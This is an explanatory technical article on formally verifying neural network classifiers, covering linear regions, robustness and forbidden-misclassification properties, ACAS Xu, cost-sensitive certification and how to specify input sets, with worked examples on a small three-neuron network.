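# Proving that a classifier never confuses particular classes, and that different activation patterns never lead to the same output

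## What a verifier is asked and what it answers

Neural network verification means proving mathematically what a trained network does. Testing checks only the inputs someone runs, while a proof covers every input in a stated set, which is usually infinite. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort their inputs into classes, and the property people most often check is that small changes to one chosen input don't change its class. An engineer may care more that the network never mistakes one particular class for another, or that two inputs activating different neurons never produce the same output.

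### A network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a function to the total. The most common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is "on" if its total is positive, and it then outputs that total unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. The last layer takes weighted sums without applying ReLU and produces one score per class. The label is the class with the highest score.

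Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),  h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

It has three classes, with scores

A = 2·h1,  B = 2·h2,  C = h3

For the input (0.9, 0.2), the three totals are 0.7, −0.7 and 0.1, so h1 = 0.7, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.1. The scores are A = 1.4, B = 0 and C = 0.1, so the label is A. For (0.8, 0.7), the totals are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, the scores are A = 0.2, B = 0 and C = 0.5, and the label is C. Both inputs switch on the same neurons, h1 and h3, but get different labels, so knowing which neurons are on is not enough to determine the label.

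It does settle the formula. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the ReLUs drop out, because an "on" neuron outputs its total and an "off" neuron outputs zero. The outputs of the first hidden layer are then linear in the inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant). The next layer takes weighted sums of those, which are linear again, and so on up to the scores. The requirement that the neurons really are in the chosen states is itself a list of linear inequalities on the input. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this layer by layer. The inputs that satisfy the list make up a linear region, and the small network has these:

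| h1, h2, h3 | Inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off, off | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 2(x1 − x2) | 0 | 0 |
| on, off, on | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2(x1 − x2) | 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| off, on, off | x2 > x1, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 2(x2 − x1) | 0 |
| off, on, on | x2 > x1, x1 + x2 > 1 | 0 | 2(x2 − x1) | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| off, off, on | x1 = x2 > 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2·x1 − 1 |
| off, off, off | x1 = x2 ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

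Three neurons could show eight combinations, but h1 and h2 cannot both be on, which leaves six. The first four are triangles between the diagonals of the unit square. The last two are pieces of the diagonal x1 = x2 and have no area. Whether they count as linear regions depends on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call regions defined by neuron states "activation regions", since several of them can share one linear function, for instance when a whole layer is off.

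Comparing the scores row by row gives the labels for the whole square. The label is A where x1 > x2 and 3·x2 < x1 + 1. Swapping x1 and x2 gives the condition for B. The label is C in a kite-shaped area with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 2/3), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1). On the last row of the table, all three scores tie at zero, so there is no label.

### Searching for an exception

A specification consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition the outputs must then meet. One specification for the small network is "If x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.4, the label is A." A more serious example comes from ACAS Xu, a prototype family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It requires that the advice always be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved this property in *Reluplex*, using an early verifier.

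Verifiers turn such a statement around. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set the two forms side by side. The user wants to know that every input in a set X leads to an output with the property ψ:

for all x in X: ψ(f(x))

The verifier looks for an exception:

there is an x in X with: not ψ(f(x))

If no input violates the specification, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat" in the tools' output), and that result proves the specification. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable ("sat") and the specification is false. The verifier then returns the input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

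An exception to the specification with 0.4 would need x1 ≥ x2 + 0.4 and a score for B or C at least as high as A's. On these inputs, A is at least 0.8 and B is zero, so B's score is always lower than A's. If h3 is off, C is zero too. If h3 is on, C ≥ A means x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 2(x1 − x2), or 3·x2 ≥ x1 + 1. Together with x1 ≥ x2 + 0.4, this forces x2 ≥ 0.7 and therefore x1 ≥ 1.1, which is outside the square. The query is therefore unsatisfiable and the specification holds. With 0.2 instead of 0.4, there are exceptions such as (0.9, 0.7), where A = 0.4 and C = 0.6.

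A verifier may also run out of time, leaving the specification neither proved nor disproved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives the scoring rules for the annual competition between these tools: 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, 0 for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

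### Exact and approximate verifiers

The hand proof treated "h3 on" and "h3 off" as separate cases. A verifier that makes as many of these splits as it needs is called exact, or complete. An approximate, or incomplete, verifier computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true scores but may be too wide to show whether the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the textbook definitions, by which a method is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An incomplete verifier can therefore be sound, but it returns "unknown" for some properties that hold.

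Suppose the specification is that every input with x1 ≥ 0.65 and x2 ≤ 0.45 gets label A. Interval bound propagation, the approximation that needs the least computation, tracks a lowest and a highest value for each neuron separately. This gives A a lower bound of 2(0.65 − 0.45) = 0.4 and C an upper bound of 1 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.45. The two ranges overlap, so the answer is "unknown". But no input produces both extremes, because A only falls to 0.4 when x1 = 0.65 and C only reaches 0.45 when x1 = 1. Splitting on h3 proves that the specification holds. When h3 is off, C is zero and A is still at least 0.4, and when h3 is on, A − C = x1 − 3·x2 + 1, which is at least 0.3 on these inputs.

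Practical tools mix the two approaches, as in branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The verifier first tries approximate bounds on the whole problem. If they fail, it picks a neuron, splits the problem into one case with that neuron on and another with it off, and computes tighter bounds for each. The two cases cover every input, so proving the property in both proves it for the whole problem. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) says that complete verifiers give a definite answer "given enough time", but that time can be very long because n neurons can mean 2ⁿ cases.

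The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries approximate bounds, and stops there. On the 3,373 problems of the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The winner also ran on a graphics processor, while SuperSimple did not, so the difference may not be due to splitting alone. A larger gap in proofs than in counterexamples is roughly what one would expect, because a proof has to cover every input in the specification and a counterexample is only one input.

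### Local robustness

The specification that researchers study most is local robustness. Take a reference input x with label i and a radius ε, and write F(x)ᵢ for the score of class i. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every class j ≠ i:  F(x′)ᵢ − F(x′)ⱼ > 0

The norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate (for an image, any single pixel), so the inputs in question fill a box around x.

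The point (0.9, 0.2) has label A. Clipped to the unit square, the box of radius 0.25 around it is the one from the previous example, x1 ≥ 0.65 and x2 ≤ 0.45, so the network is robust there at that radius. For larger radii, the corner to check is (0.9 − ε, 0.2 + ε), where A leads C by 1.3 − 4ε and B by 1.4 − 4ε. The lead over C reaches zero at ε = 0.325, so the network is robust at this point exactly when the radius is below 0.325.

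A proof of this kind covers only the inputs inside the box. How much that matters depends on how large the box is compared with the distances between real inputs. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured those distances on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In every class, the two closest images were well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius used for MNIST in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP. Geng, Le and colleagues give it as the largest in the whole competition, but Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, also list a benchmark of small colour photographs with radii of up to 16/255, about 0.063. Radii have not grown much since. A 2026 benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provably robust uses 1/255 to 8/255.

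One MNIST test image, a 1, is 0.5294 from the nearest training image. Geng and colleagues found an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away, that the network labels 8. A robustness proof around the training image therefore can't extend to a distance of 0.2, let alone to the test image.

Even a better network would not allow large enough boxes if they all had the same radius. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. Boxes of radius 0.37 around those two images overlap, and an input in the overlap would need both labels. So for any network that classifies its training images correctly, boxes of equal radius can't be large enough to contain a test image that is 0.53 from the nearest training image.

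The comparison is a little unfair to local robustness, which is a defence against small, deliberate tampering and was never meant to describe what a 1 looks like. The distance measure also exaggerates the differences between images, because shifting a pen stroke by a pixel or two turns some pixel from black to white, which already counts as a distance close to 1. But local robustness still guarantees very little about new digits. Geng and colleagues report that boxes around the training images cover 0% of MNIST test images.

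The formula also covers "every class j ≠ i", so it doesn't distinguish between mistakes. In VNN-COMP, a robustness query lists the other classes as alternatives, and an input on which any of them wins is a counterexample. For the earlier input (0.9, 0.2) with ε = 0.34, the verifier can return (0.56, 0.54), where the scores are A = 0.04, B = 0 and C = 0.1, so local robustness fails. Yet A still leads B by at least 0.04 everywhere in the box, so the network cannot mistake any of these inputs for B. If confusion with B is dangerous and confusion with C is harmless, the verifier still returns "violated" even though the network never makes the dangerous mistake on these inputs.

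## Forbidding one particular misclassification

An engineer who worries about only one wrong label can require a weaker property than local robustness. There are two such properties, and they are easy to confuse.

Let X be a set of inputs, i the right class for them, and j the wrong label to rule out. As before, F(x)ₖ is the score of class k. A forbidden misclassification is the requirement that no input in X gets label j:

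for every x in X there is a class k ≠ j with F(x)ₖ ≥ F(x)ⱼ

A margin property is the requirement that the right class outscores the wrong one throughout X:

for every x in X: F(x)ᵢ > F(x)ⱼ

The margin property implies the prohibition, because a class can't have the highest score if another class outscores it. The reverse does not hold. The small network gives a counterexample if the right label is A for all inputs with x1 in [0.90, 0.95] and x2 in [0.96, 1.00]. On this box x2 exceeds x1 by 0.01 to 0.10, so B scores between 0.02 and 0.20 while A scores zero, and the margin property fails on every input. But C scores at least 0.86, so the network always outputs C and the prohibition on B holds.

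A margin property also constrains only the classes it names. Wherever h1 is on, x1 is greater than x2, so A's score is positive and B's is zero. That rules out B on half the unit square, but not C. At (1, 0.9), A scores 0.2 and C scores 0.9.

### The queries

An exception to "never j on X" is an input that does get label j, which means that j beats all the other classes at once:

there is an x in X with: F(x)ⱼ > F(x)ₖ for every k ≠ j

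With K classes this is a single query containing K − 1 inequalities, all of which must hold together. An exception to the margin property needs only one inequality:

there is an x in X with: F(x)ⱼ ≥ F(x)ᵢ

Full robustness requires the margin property to hold for every wrong class, so a classifier with K classes needs K − 1 proofs, or nine for ten digits. If the verifier receives these as separate queries, a failed robustness proof can still rule out some wrong classes. For example, local robustness fails on the box of radius 0.34 around (0.9, 0.2). The query for C returns a counterexample, but the query for B is unsatisfiable, so the classifier never outputs B in that box.

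The prohibition is the weaker requirement, so it holds more often, but it can be harder to prove. Consider the box with x1 in [0.6, 0.7] and x2 in [0.2, 0.7]. A does not outscore B everywhere in the box, because at (0.6, 0.7) the scores are A = 0, B = 0.2 and C = 0.3. C does not outscore B everywhere either, because at (0.6, 0.2) the scores are A = 0.8, B = 0 and C = 0. So no single margin property can show that B is never the label, but splitting on h1 can. When h1 is on, A is positive and B is zero. When h1 is off, C − B = 3·x1 − x2 − 1, which is at least 0.1 on this box. An approximate verifier that bounds one score difference at a time over the whole box would return "unknown", however tight its bounds.

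When all three scores are zero there is no label, but software still has to return a class and usually picks the tied class listed first. Solvers built on linear programming handle "at least" more readily than "greater than", so the practical query for a prohibition is often F(x)ⱼ ≥ F(x)ₖ. If that query is unsatisfiable, the proof also excludes ties, but if it is satisfiable, the counterexample may be only a tie. For the set x1 ≥ x2, where B's score is always zero, the query with "≥" returns inputs such as (0.3, 0.3), although B never wins.

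Near-ties also cause trouble, because two programs can round the same scores differently. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues re-ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample's scores satisfied the query only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that produced it got full points, but the organisers did not count it as evidence against a tool that had reported a proof.

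### Advice an aircraft must not receive

The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks from the first section. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The advice with the lowest score is chosen, so every inequality above is reversed.

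Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of which forbid named advice:

| Property | Situation | Forbidden advice | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, flying towards the aircraft | Clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder at the same distance ahead, flying away but more slowly | Clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all 42 | 3.5 hours |
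| 7 | Large vertical separation, intruder anywhere within 60,760 feet | Strong left, strong right | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left", intruder behind and to the right | Everything except clear of conflict and weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

Property 3 is a forbidden misclassification in the sense above. Its input set is a box in which the angle to the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the intruder's heading is nearly opposite, and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. A counterexample would be an input in this box for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores. The proof shows only that the network never advises the pilot to carry on for inputs in this box. It doesn't show that the network recommends the right turn, or even the same turn throughout the box.

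Katz and colleagues left three networks out of properties 3 and 4. These networks cover cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. Carrying on is presumably acceptable in these cases.

Properties 7 and 8 each forbid several labels, so their negations contain an "or". An exception to property 8 is an input on which weak right, strong right or strong left scores lower than both permitted labels. Checking for one takes three small queries, one per forbidden label, with two inequalities each. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to property 8 that exposed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table it was meant to replace, and they planned to retrain the network. Their verifier timed out on property 7, which they attribute to the particular network and to the size of the input region, which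 covers every angle and nearly every speed.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The annual competition turned the ten properties into 186 problems by running properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In 2021, Bak and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per problem, and four tools each settled 185 of the 186, with 138 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Katz and colleagues had needed an average of 11 minutes per network for property 3 alone, on different hardware. The 2026 competition used the same 186 problems and time limit. It also included a benchmark that rewrites the networks from older problems, including ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who contributed the benchmark, explain that many existing problems are now too easy or too hard to distinguish between verifiers.

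So for networks with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, prohibitions of this kind are close to routine. Image classifiers are another matter.

### Single forbidden labels on images

The 2021 competition included a benchmark that tests for only one wrong label per image. It uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten numbered classes. For a photograph of class N, the specification is that no image within a given radius of it gets label N + 1, with the last class wrapping round to the first. The Marabou verifier team supplied three networks, with 2,568, 4,944 and 10,528 ReLUs, and chose radii of 0.012 and 0.024, about 3 and 6 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

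The tools proved almost nothing, even though a single forbidden label might seem much easier to prove than robustness against all nine. α,β-CROWN found one proof and 52 counterexamples, and no other tool found any proofs. Three others found 52 or 53 counterexamples each. These are real confusions, which better verifiers would not remove. The benchmark's description mentions no training for robustness, and without it, tiny perturbations can usually change a network's answer to any chosen label. The pairs are also arbitrary. In the usual numbering, the N + 1 rule forbids classifying airplanes as automobiles and cats as deer, and an engineer is unlikely to need exactly those ten prohibitions.

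*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) had more success on MNIST by choosing the input set differently. The tool learns rules about neurons inside the network from training images, and each rule defines a set of inputs. For each rule, it uses Marabou to check, one wrong digit at a time, whether any input in the set can be classified as that digit. An unsatisfiable query rules out that digit for the whole set. The network has two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and 10 neurons.

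For the digit 5, the rule limits the values of neurons in the ten-neuron layer. It fits 4,332 training images, about 81% of the fives. Marabou excluded all nine wrong labels in 15 seconds. The rule for the digit 2 lists neurons of the 32-neuron layer that must be on or off, and fits 917 images, about 16% of the twos. For this rule, Marabou excluded the labels 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole run took 20 minutes.

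The robustness proof for the digit 2 failed overall, but its result is still useful. The separate queries show that six of the nine confusions are impossible on the set, and which three remain open. Those three may be real. Among held-out images that fit the rule, the network correctly recognised 94.66% as twos, so the other 5% or so were either not twos or got another label.

Gopinath and colleagues prove the property only for inputs that fit the rule and also stay within certain ranges. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value that a pixel, or a neuron in the chosen layer, takes over the training images that fit the rule. With thousands of fives, many pixels in the middle probably range from black to white, so the ranges on the neurons presumably exclude more inputs than the ranges on the pixels. If some queries fail, the tool first shrinks the ranges on the neurons to the values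 of one training image and then does the same with the pixels. The last step always succeeds, since it checks an image whose label is already known, so a result of "proved" means little unless one also knows which step produced it. The proof for the digit 5 came at the first step. The tool also searches only for a wrong class with a strictly higher score, so its proofs don't exclude ties.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

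A designer worried about several mistakes can list the harm of each in a table. In Zhang and Evans (2018), *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, the entry C(i, j) is the harm done if someone alters an input of class i so that it gets label j, and it is zero if that mistake doesn't matter. An image of class i counts as certified if, for every j with a positive entry, a verifier can prove that class i scores at least as high as j everywhere within radius ε. This is the margin property for each such j, except that it permits ties.

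They also train the network to make these proofs succeed. Write J(x, i, j) for the verifier's guaranteed lower bound on the score of class i minus the score of class j, over the box around image x. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus α times a penalty, where α sets the balance between accuracy and protection. The penalty for an image of class i is

log(1 + Σⱼ C(i, j)·exp(−J(x, i, j)))

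When the right class is provably far ahead of every costly label, the exponentials and the penalty are both close to zero. The penalty grows with the cost and the size of the shortfall if the bound for a costly label is negative. Labels with zero cost drop out of the sum, so the network can use its capacity to avoid the confusions that have a cost.

Zhang and Evans compared this with a network trained for robustness against all mistakes equally. For the comparison they used ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images that the verifier could not certify against the listed mistakes:

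| Data | Mistakes that count | Trained against all mistakes | Trained against these mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 labelled 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| MNIST | 6 labelled 5 | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| MNIST | 4 labelled 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | 8 labelled anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST | Any odd digit labelled anything else | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog labelled bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
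| CIFAR-10 | Cat labelled airplane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any animal labelled as a vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any vehicle labelled as an animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The improvement is largest when only one pair of classes counts and shrinks as more pairs are added, as one would expect, since the comparison network is already designed to protect against every misclassification. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly suffered. On MNIST the error rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.5%, against 3.39% for the comparison network. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 31.80% to about 27% in most of the tests, which is still poor by current standards.

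The percentages are upper limits on the share of images that can actually be misclassified this way. The verifier is approximate, so an image it can't certify may still be safe. It also bounds the margin between two digits' scores, so an altered 4 counts as a failure if 9 outscores 4, even when a third digit scores highest and the network doesn't label the image 9. Before any robust training, this method could not certify any MNIST image against even one wrong digit.

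Costs can also be graded by how serious each mistake is. Zhang and Evans imagine a forger who alters the digits on a cheque, and set the cost of reading i as j to (i − j)² when j is larger, and to zero otherwise. The average provable cost per image (the sum of the costs of all mistakes the verifier couldn't exclude) fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

Their method works only for small networks and small perturbations, because it has to push bounds through every layer during training. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, published at the ICML conference in 2025, avoid this by never looking inside the network. Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pₖ the probability of label k on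 a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the right label i is the most probable, the smoothed classifier keeps it for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

(σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(largest pₖ among all wrong labels)]

Xin and colleagues change the second term. If only some wrong labels matter, the maximum is taken over those alone, and if only one label j matters, the term is Φ⁻¹(pⱼ). The resulting radius is never smaller than the standard one. For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and a scan of a malignant tumour gets the labels "malignant", "unclear" and "benign" with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The standard radius is 0.16, because it depends on "unclear", the second most probable label. The radius within which the smoothed classifier can't return "benign" is 0.47.

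Unlike the other guarantees in this section, this one gives a radius that is correct only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, because nobody can compute the probabilities exactly and the method estimates them from samples. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for each answer, and not to the network on its own. However, the method works for deep image networks and medical images that Zhang and Evans could not handle.

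### Keeping mistakes within a group

With many classes, writing a cost for each pair becomes tedious, and what people often want is that mistakes stay reasonable. A vision system in a car may take a dog for a cat, to use the example of Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, but should not take a tree for another car. They assign a distance d(i, j) to every pair of classes and require the expected distance from the true class i to stay below a threshold t:

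Σⱼ d(i, j)·P(j | x) ≤ t

The network computes the probability of class j from its scores with the softmax formula, P(j | x) = exp(F(x)ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(F(x)ₖ). The requirement is therefore not linear in the scores, so a verifier that accepts only weighted sums of scores can't handle it in this form.

Qin and colleagues first multiply both sides by the softmax denominator, which is always positive. This leaves

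Σⱼ (d(i, j) − t)·exp(F(x)ⱼ) ≤ 0

Only the exponentials are now nonlinear. If a score is known to lie between l and u, then on that interval exp lies below the straight line joining its values at l and u, and above each of its tangents. Replacing the curve with the region between these lines gives a linear program whose optimal value is an upper bound on the left-hand side. If the bound is at most zero, the property holds. The method is sound but incomplete, like the other approximate verifiers.

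They tested it on CIFAR-10 with distances from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. A truck is at distance 0.00 from an automobile, a cat 0.13 from a dog, and an airplane 0.28 from a cat. The threshold was 0.23. For each radius they measured the share of test images with a proof and the share for which a gradient-based search with 20 random restarts found no counterexample. The true share of images with no counterexample lies between the two. Up to a radius of 6/255, the two shares differed by less than 0.9 percentage points, so the approximation had very little effect on the results. Each image took 3 to 10 seconds on a network with 860,000 parameters.

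The method is more convincing than the specification. All distances between two vehicles or two animals are at most 0.22, and all distances between a vehicle and an animal are at least 0.26, so a threshold of 0.23 separates the two kinds of mistake, but only if the network puts all its probability on one class. Suppose it gives an image of an airplane 80% "cat" and 20% "airplane". The expected distance is 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, which is below the threshold, so the property holds even though the label is "cat". It would still hold with up to 82% on "cat". To rule out "cat" as the label, the threshold would have to be below 0.14, because "cat" can only be the label if it is at least as probable as "airplane", and the smallest expected distance then comes from an even split between the two.

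One network provably satisfied the property on 93.5% of test images and another on 84.3%. Pictures of their decision boundaries also showed fewer animal labels among the vehicles for the first network. The proofs therefore seem useful for comparing networks, but at this threshold they're too weak to guarantee that no vehicle gets an animal label.

That guarantee doesn't need a nonlinear property. For an image of a truck, one can forbid the six animal labels one by one, each with its own query, or require "truck" to outscore all six, as Zhang and Evans do. The first option fits the aim better. If "automobile" scores highest, "deer" second and "truck" third, the network has stayed within the group and the prohibition holds, but the margin property fails because "deer" outscores "truck". The expected distance is the better choice when a later stage of the system uses the probabilities and not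 just the label.

### Testing for the same confusions

Instead of proving such properties, most developers run the network on labelled test images and tabulate how often each class gets each wrong label (a confusion matrix). This needs no verifier, works on networks of any size and, unlike the proofs above, measures how often the mistake happens on ordinary inputs. If none of 1,000 airplane images gets the label "cat", the rate on similar images is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A targeted search, which alters an image step by step to raise the score of one chosen label, often finds rarer failures, as the CIFAR-10 benchmark shows.

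Neither method can show that a confusion is impossible, so Katz and colleagues consider the 1.5 million simulated encounters of earlier certification work insufficient for ACAS Xu. Simulation had, however, already revealed the disagreement behind the counterexample to property 8.

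## Saying which inputs the prohibition covers

"The network never labels a stop sign 'speed limit'" is a forbidden misclassification property, and only its input set X is imprecise. For the collision-avoidance networks, X was a list of ranges, and for the images it was either a box around one picture or ranges learned from training data. For the stop-sign property, X should contain every picture of a stop sign, and nobody can write that set as inequalities over pixels.

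### Why nobody can write the set down

A verifier needs a mathematical definition of the input set. For a class that people recognise by sight, such a definition would already solve the classification task, so every proof about such a class covers a substitute set. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make this argument in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, using stop signs as the example. A formula would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of all possible stop signs, and anyone who had it could use it as the detector, without machine learning.

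A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs, but any description it can encode will work, including a second neural network. The set of all possible images is easy to write, since every pixel lies between 0 and 1. However, no useful network satisfies the prohibition on that set, because it includes speed-limit signs.

The claim that a definition would already solve the task is easier to dispute, because a proof doesn't need an exact definition. It could use a larger set that contains all stop signs. If the network never outputs "speed limit" on that set, it never outputs it on a stop sign. But such a set is hardly easier to find than an exact definition. If the network labels every speed-limit sign correctly, the set can't contain any of them, so checking whether a picture belongs to the set would tell stop signs from speed-limit signs without error.

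A better objection is that a definition can give a way to generate the members of a set without giving a way to recognise them. For example, a rendering program can draw stop signs from any angle and in any light. This defines an exact set of images, even though the program can't check whether a given photograph belongs to it. So defining the set doesn't require solving the classification task. The remaining obstacle is practical, since no renderer draws every stop sign that a camera will photograph, with every sticker and patch of snow.

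So the conclusion holds for camera images, but it rests on experience rather than logic. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise definition. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) also describes this as an unsolved problem.

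A substitute set may leave out real stop signs, in which case even a sound proof doesn't cover them. It may also include pictures that aren't stop signs. Meaningless pictures don't invalidate a proof, but they make one harder to find and can lead to useless counterexamples. For example, if the verifier returns grey noise that the network labels "speed limit", we learn nothing about stop signs. Including real speed-limit signs is worse, because a proof would then show that the network misreads them.

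### Ranges of physical quantities and boxes around data

The problem mostly doesn't arise for networks whose inputs have units, because an engineer can write "straight ahead" as a range of angles. The ranges still leave out some real cases. For example, property 3 of ACAS Xu doesn't cover an intruder 1,400 feet ahead, because its range of distances starts at 1,500 feet. But anyone who reads the ranges can see which cases they leave out, and nearly every combination of values inside them could occur in practice.

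Pixels have brightness ranges too, but these barely constrain what a picture shows, so the usual substitute is a box around data. Small boxes around single images leave out almost everything, as Geng and colleagues found on MNIST. A large box around many images includes too much, as the small network illustrates.

Suppose a class consists of the inputs with x1 ≥ x2 + 0.3, but we don't know this rule and have only three known members, (0.5, 0.1), (0.7, 0.35) and (0.95, 0.6). The forbidden label is B. The smallest box around the three points has x1 from 0.5 to 0.95 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.6. A verifier finds a counterexample at the corner (0.5, 0.6), where the scores are A = 0, B = 0.2 and C = 0.1. This point isn't a member, because x2 exceeds x1. The network never gives a member label B, since B's score is zero wherever x1 exceeds x2. The box also leaves out members such as (1, 0).

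Tilting the box so that its sides run along the diagonals helps with the corner. The box around the three points is then defined by 0.35 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 0.4 and 0.6 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1.55. A scores at least 0.7 and B scores zero everywhere in this box, so the prohibition holds. But the tilted box is a thin strip that leaves out even more of the class.

The number of corners in a box doubles with each added dimension. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* defines its boxes over a network's internal values instead of over image pixels. The network, ResNet18, turns each picture into 512 numbers, from which a last linear layer computes scores for ten classes. Each class has a box that spans the lowest to the highest value of each number among the images that the network puts in that class. Such a box has 2⁵¹² corners, and the whole dataset has about 26,000 photographs,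 so nearly every corner combines extremes that never occur together in the data.

A narrower version groups the images of a class by activation pattern and draws one box around each group, which gives eleven boxes for trucks and ten for cars. The queries take a few seconds at most, because only a linear layer follows. Activation patterns can also serve as input sets themselves.

The choice of images matters as much as the shape of the box. These boxes surround the images that the network labels "truck" or, in a stricter version, the trucks it labels correctly. That suits the paper's question of whether the network's labels are based on good reasons, but it would be a mistake for a prohibition. Trucks that the network mislabels aren't used to draw the box, so the box may well leave out the cases the prohibition is about.

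### A second network that decides what belongs

Xie and colleagues propose training another network, g, to recognise stop signs, and letting it define the set. If f is the network under test, the verifier searches for

an x with: g(x) = "stop sign" and f(x) = "speed limit"

A verifier treats a network as a list of equations, so it can treat two networks with a shared input as one longer list. The preprint of *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* gives the translation and the changes that the verifier Marabou needed. Marabou had to accept several networks in one query, track which variables belong to which network, and report counterexamples that involve more than one network.

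The proof leaves out stop signs that g misses and includes whatever g wrongly accepts. If f and g both fail on the same inputs, such as signs half covered in snow, the verifier won't find the failure. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. But this makes proofs harder to get, because the verifier returns any input on which the networks conflict, whichever is wrong, and independently trained networks have no particular reason to agree on noise.

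Their experiment used a stronger requirement than a prohibition, namely that f must output class c whenever g detects c. They tested it on MNIST and a dataset of German traffic signs, using ten classes from each and five pairs of networks per class. The networks were tiny. For MNIST, both f and g had three hidden layers of ten neurons each. For the traffic signs, which were shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of twelve neurons each and g had three of five each.

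On the digits, the verifier timed out on one problem and found counterexamples to all the others. On the traffic signs, it proved the requirement for every pair of networks, but these proofs are probably empty. Xie and colleagues believe that g never detected its class at such a low resolution, in which case the requirement holds for any f. The preprint reports the same proofs and mentions the low resolution, but doesn't say that the proofs may be empty.

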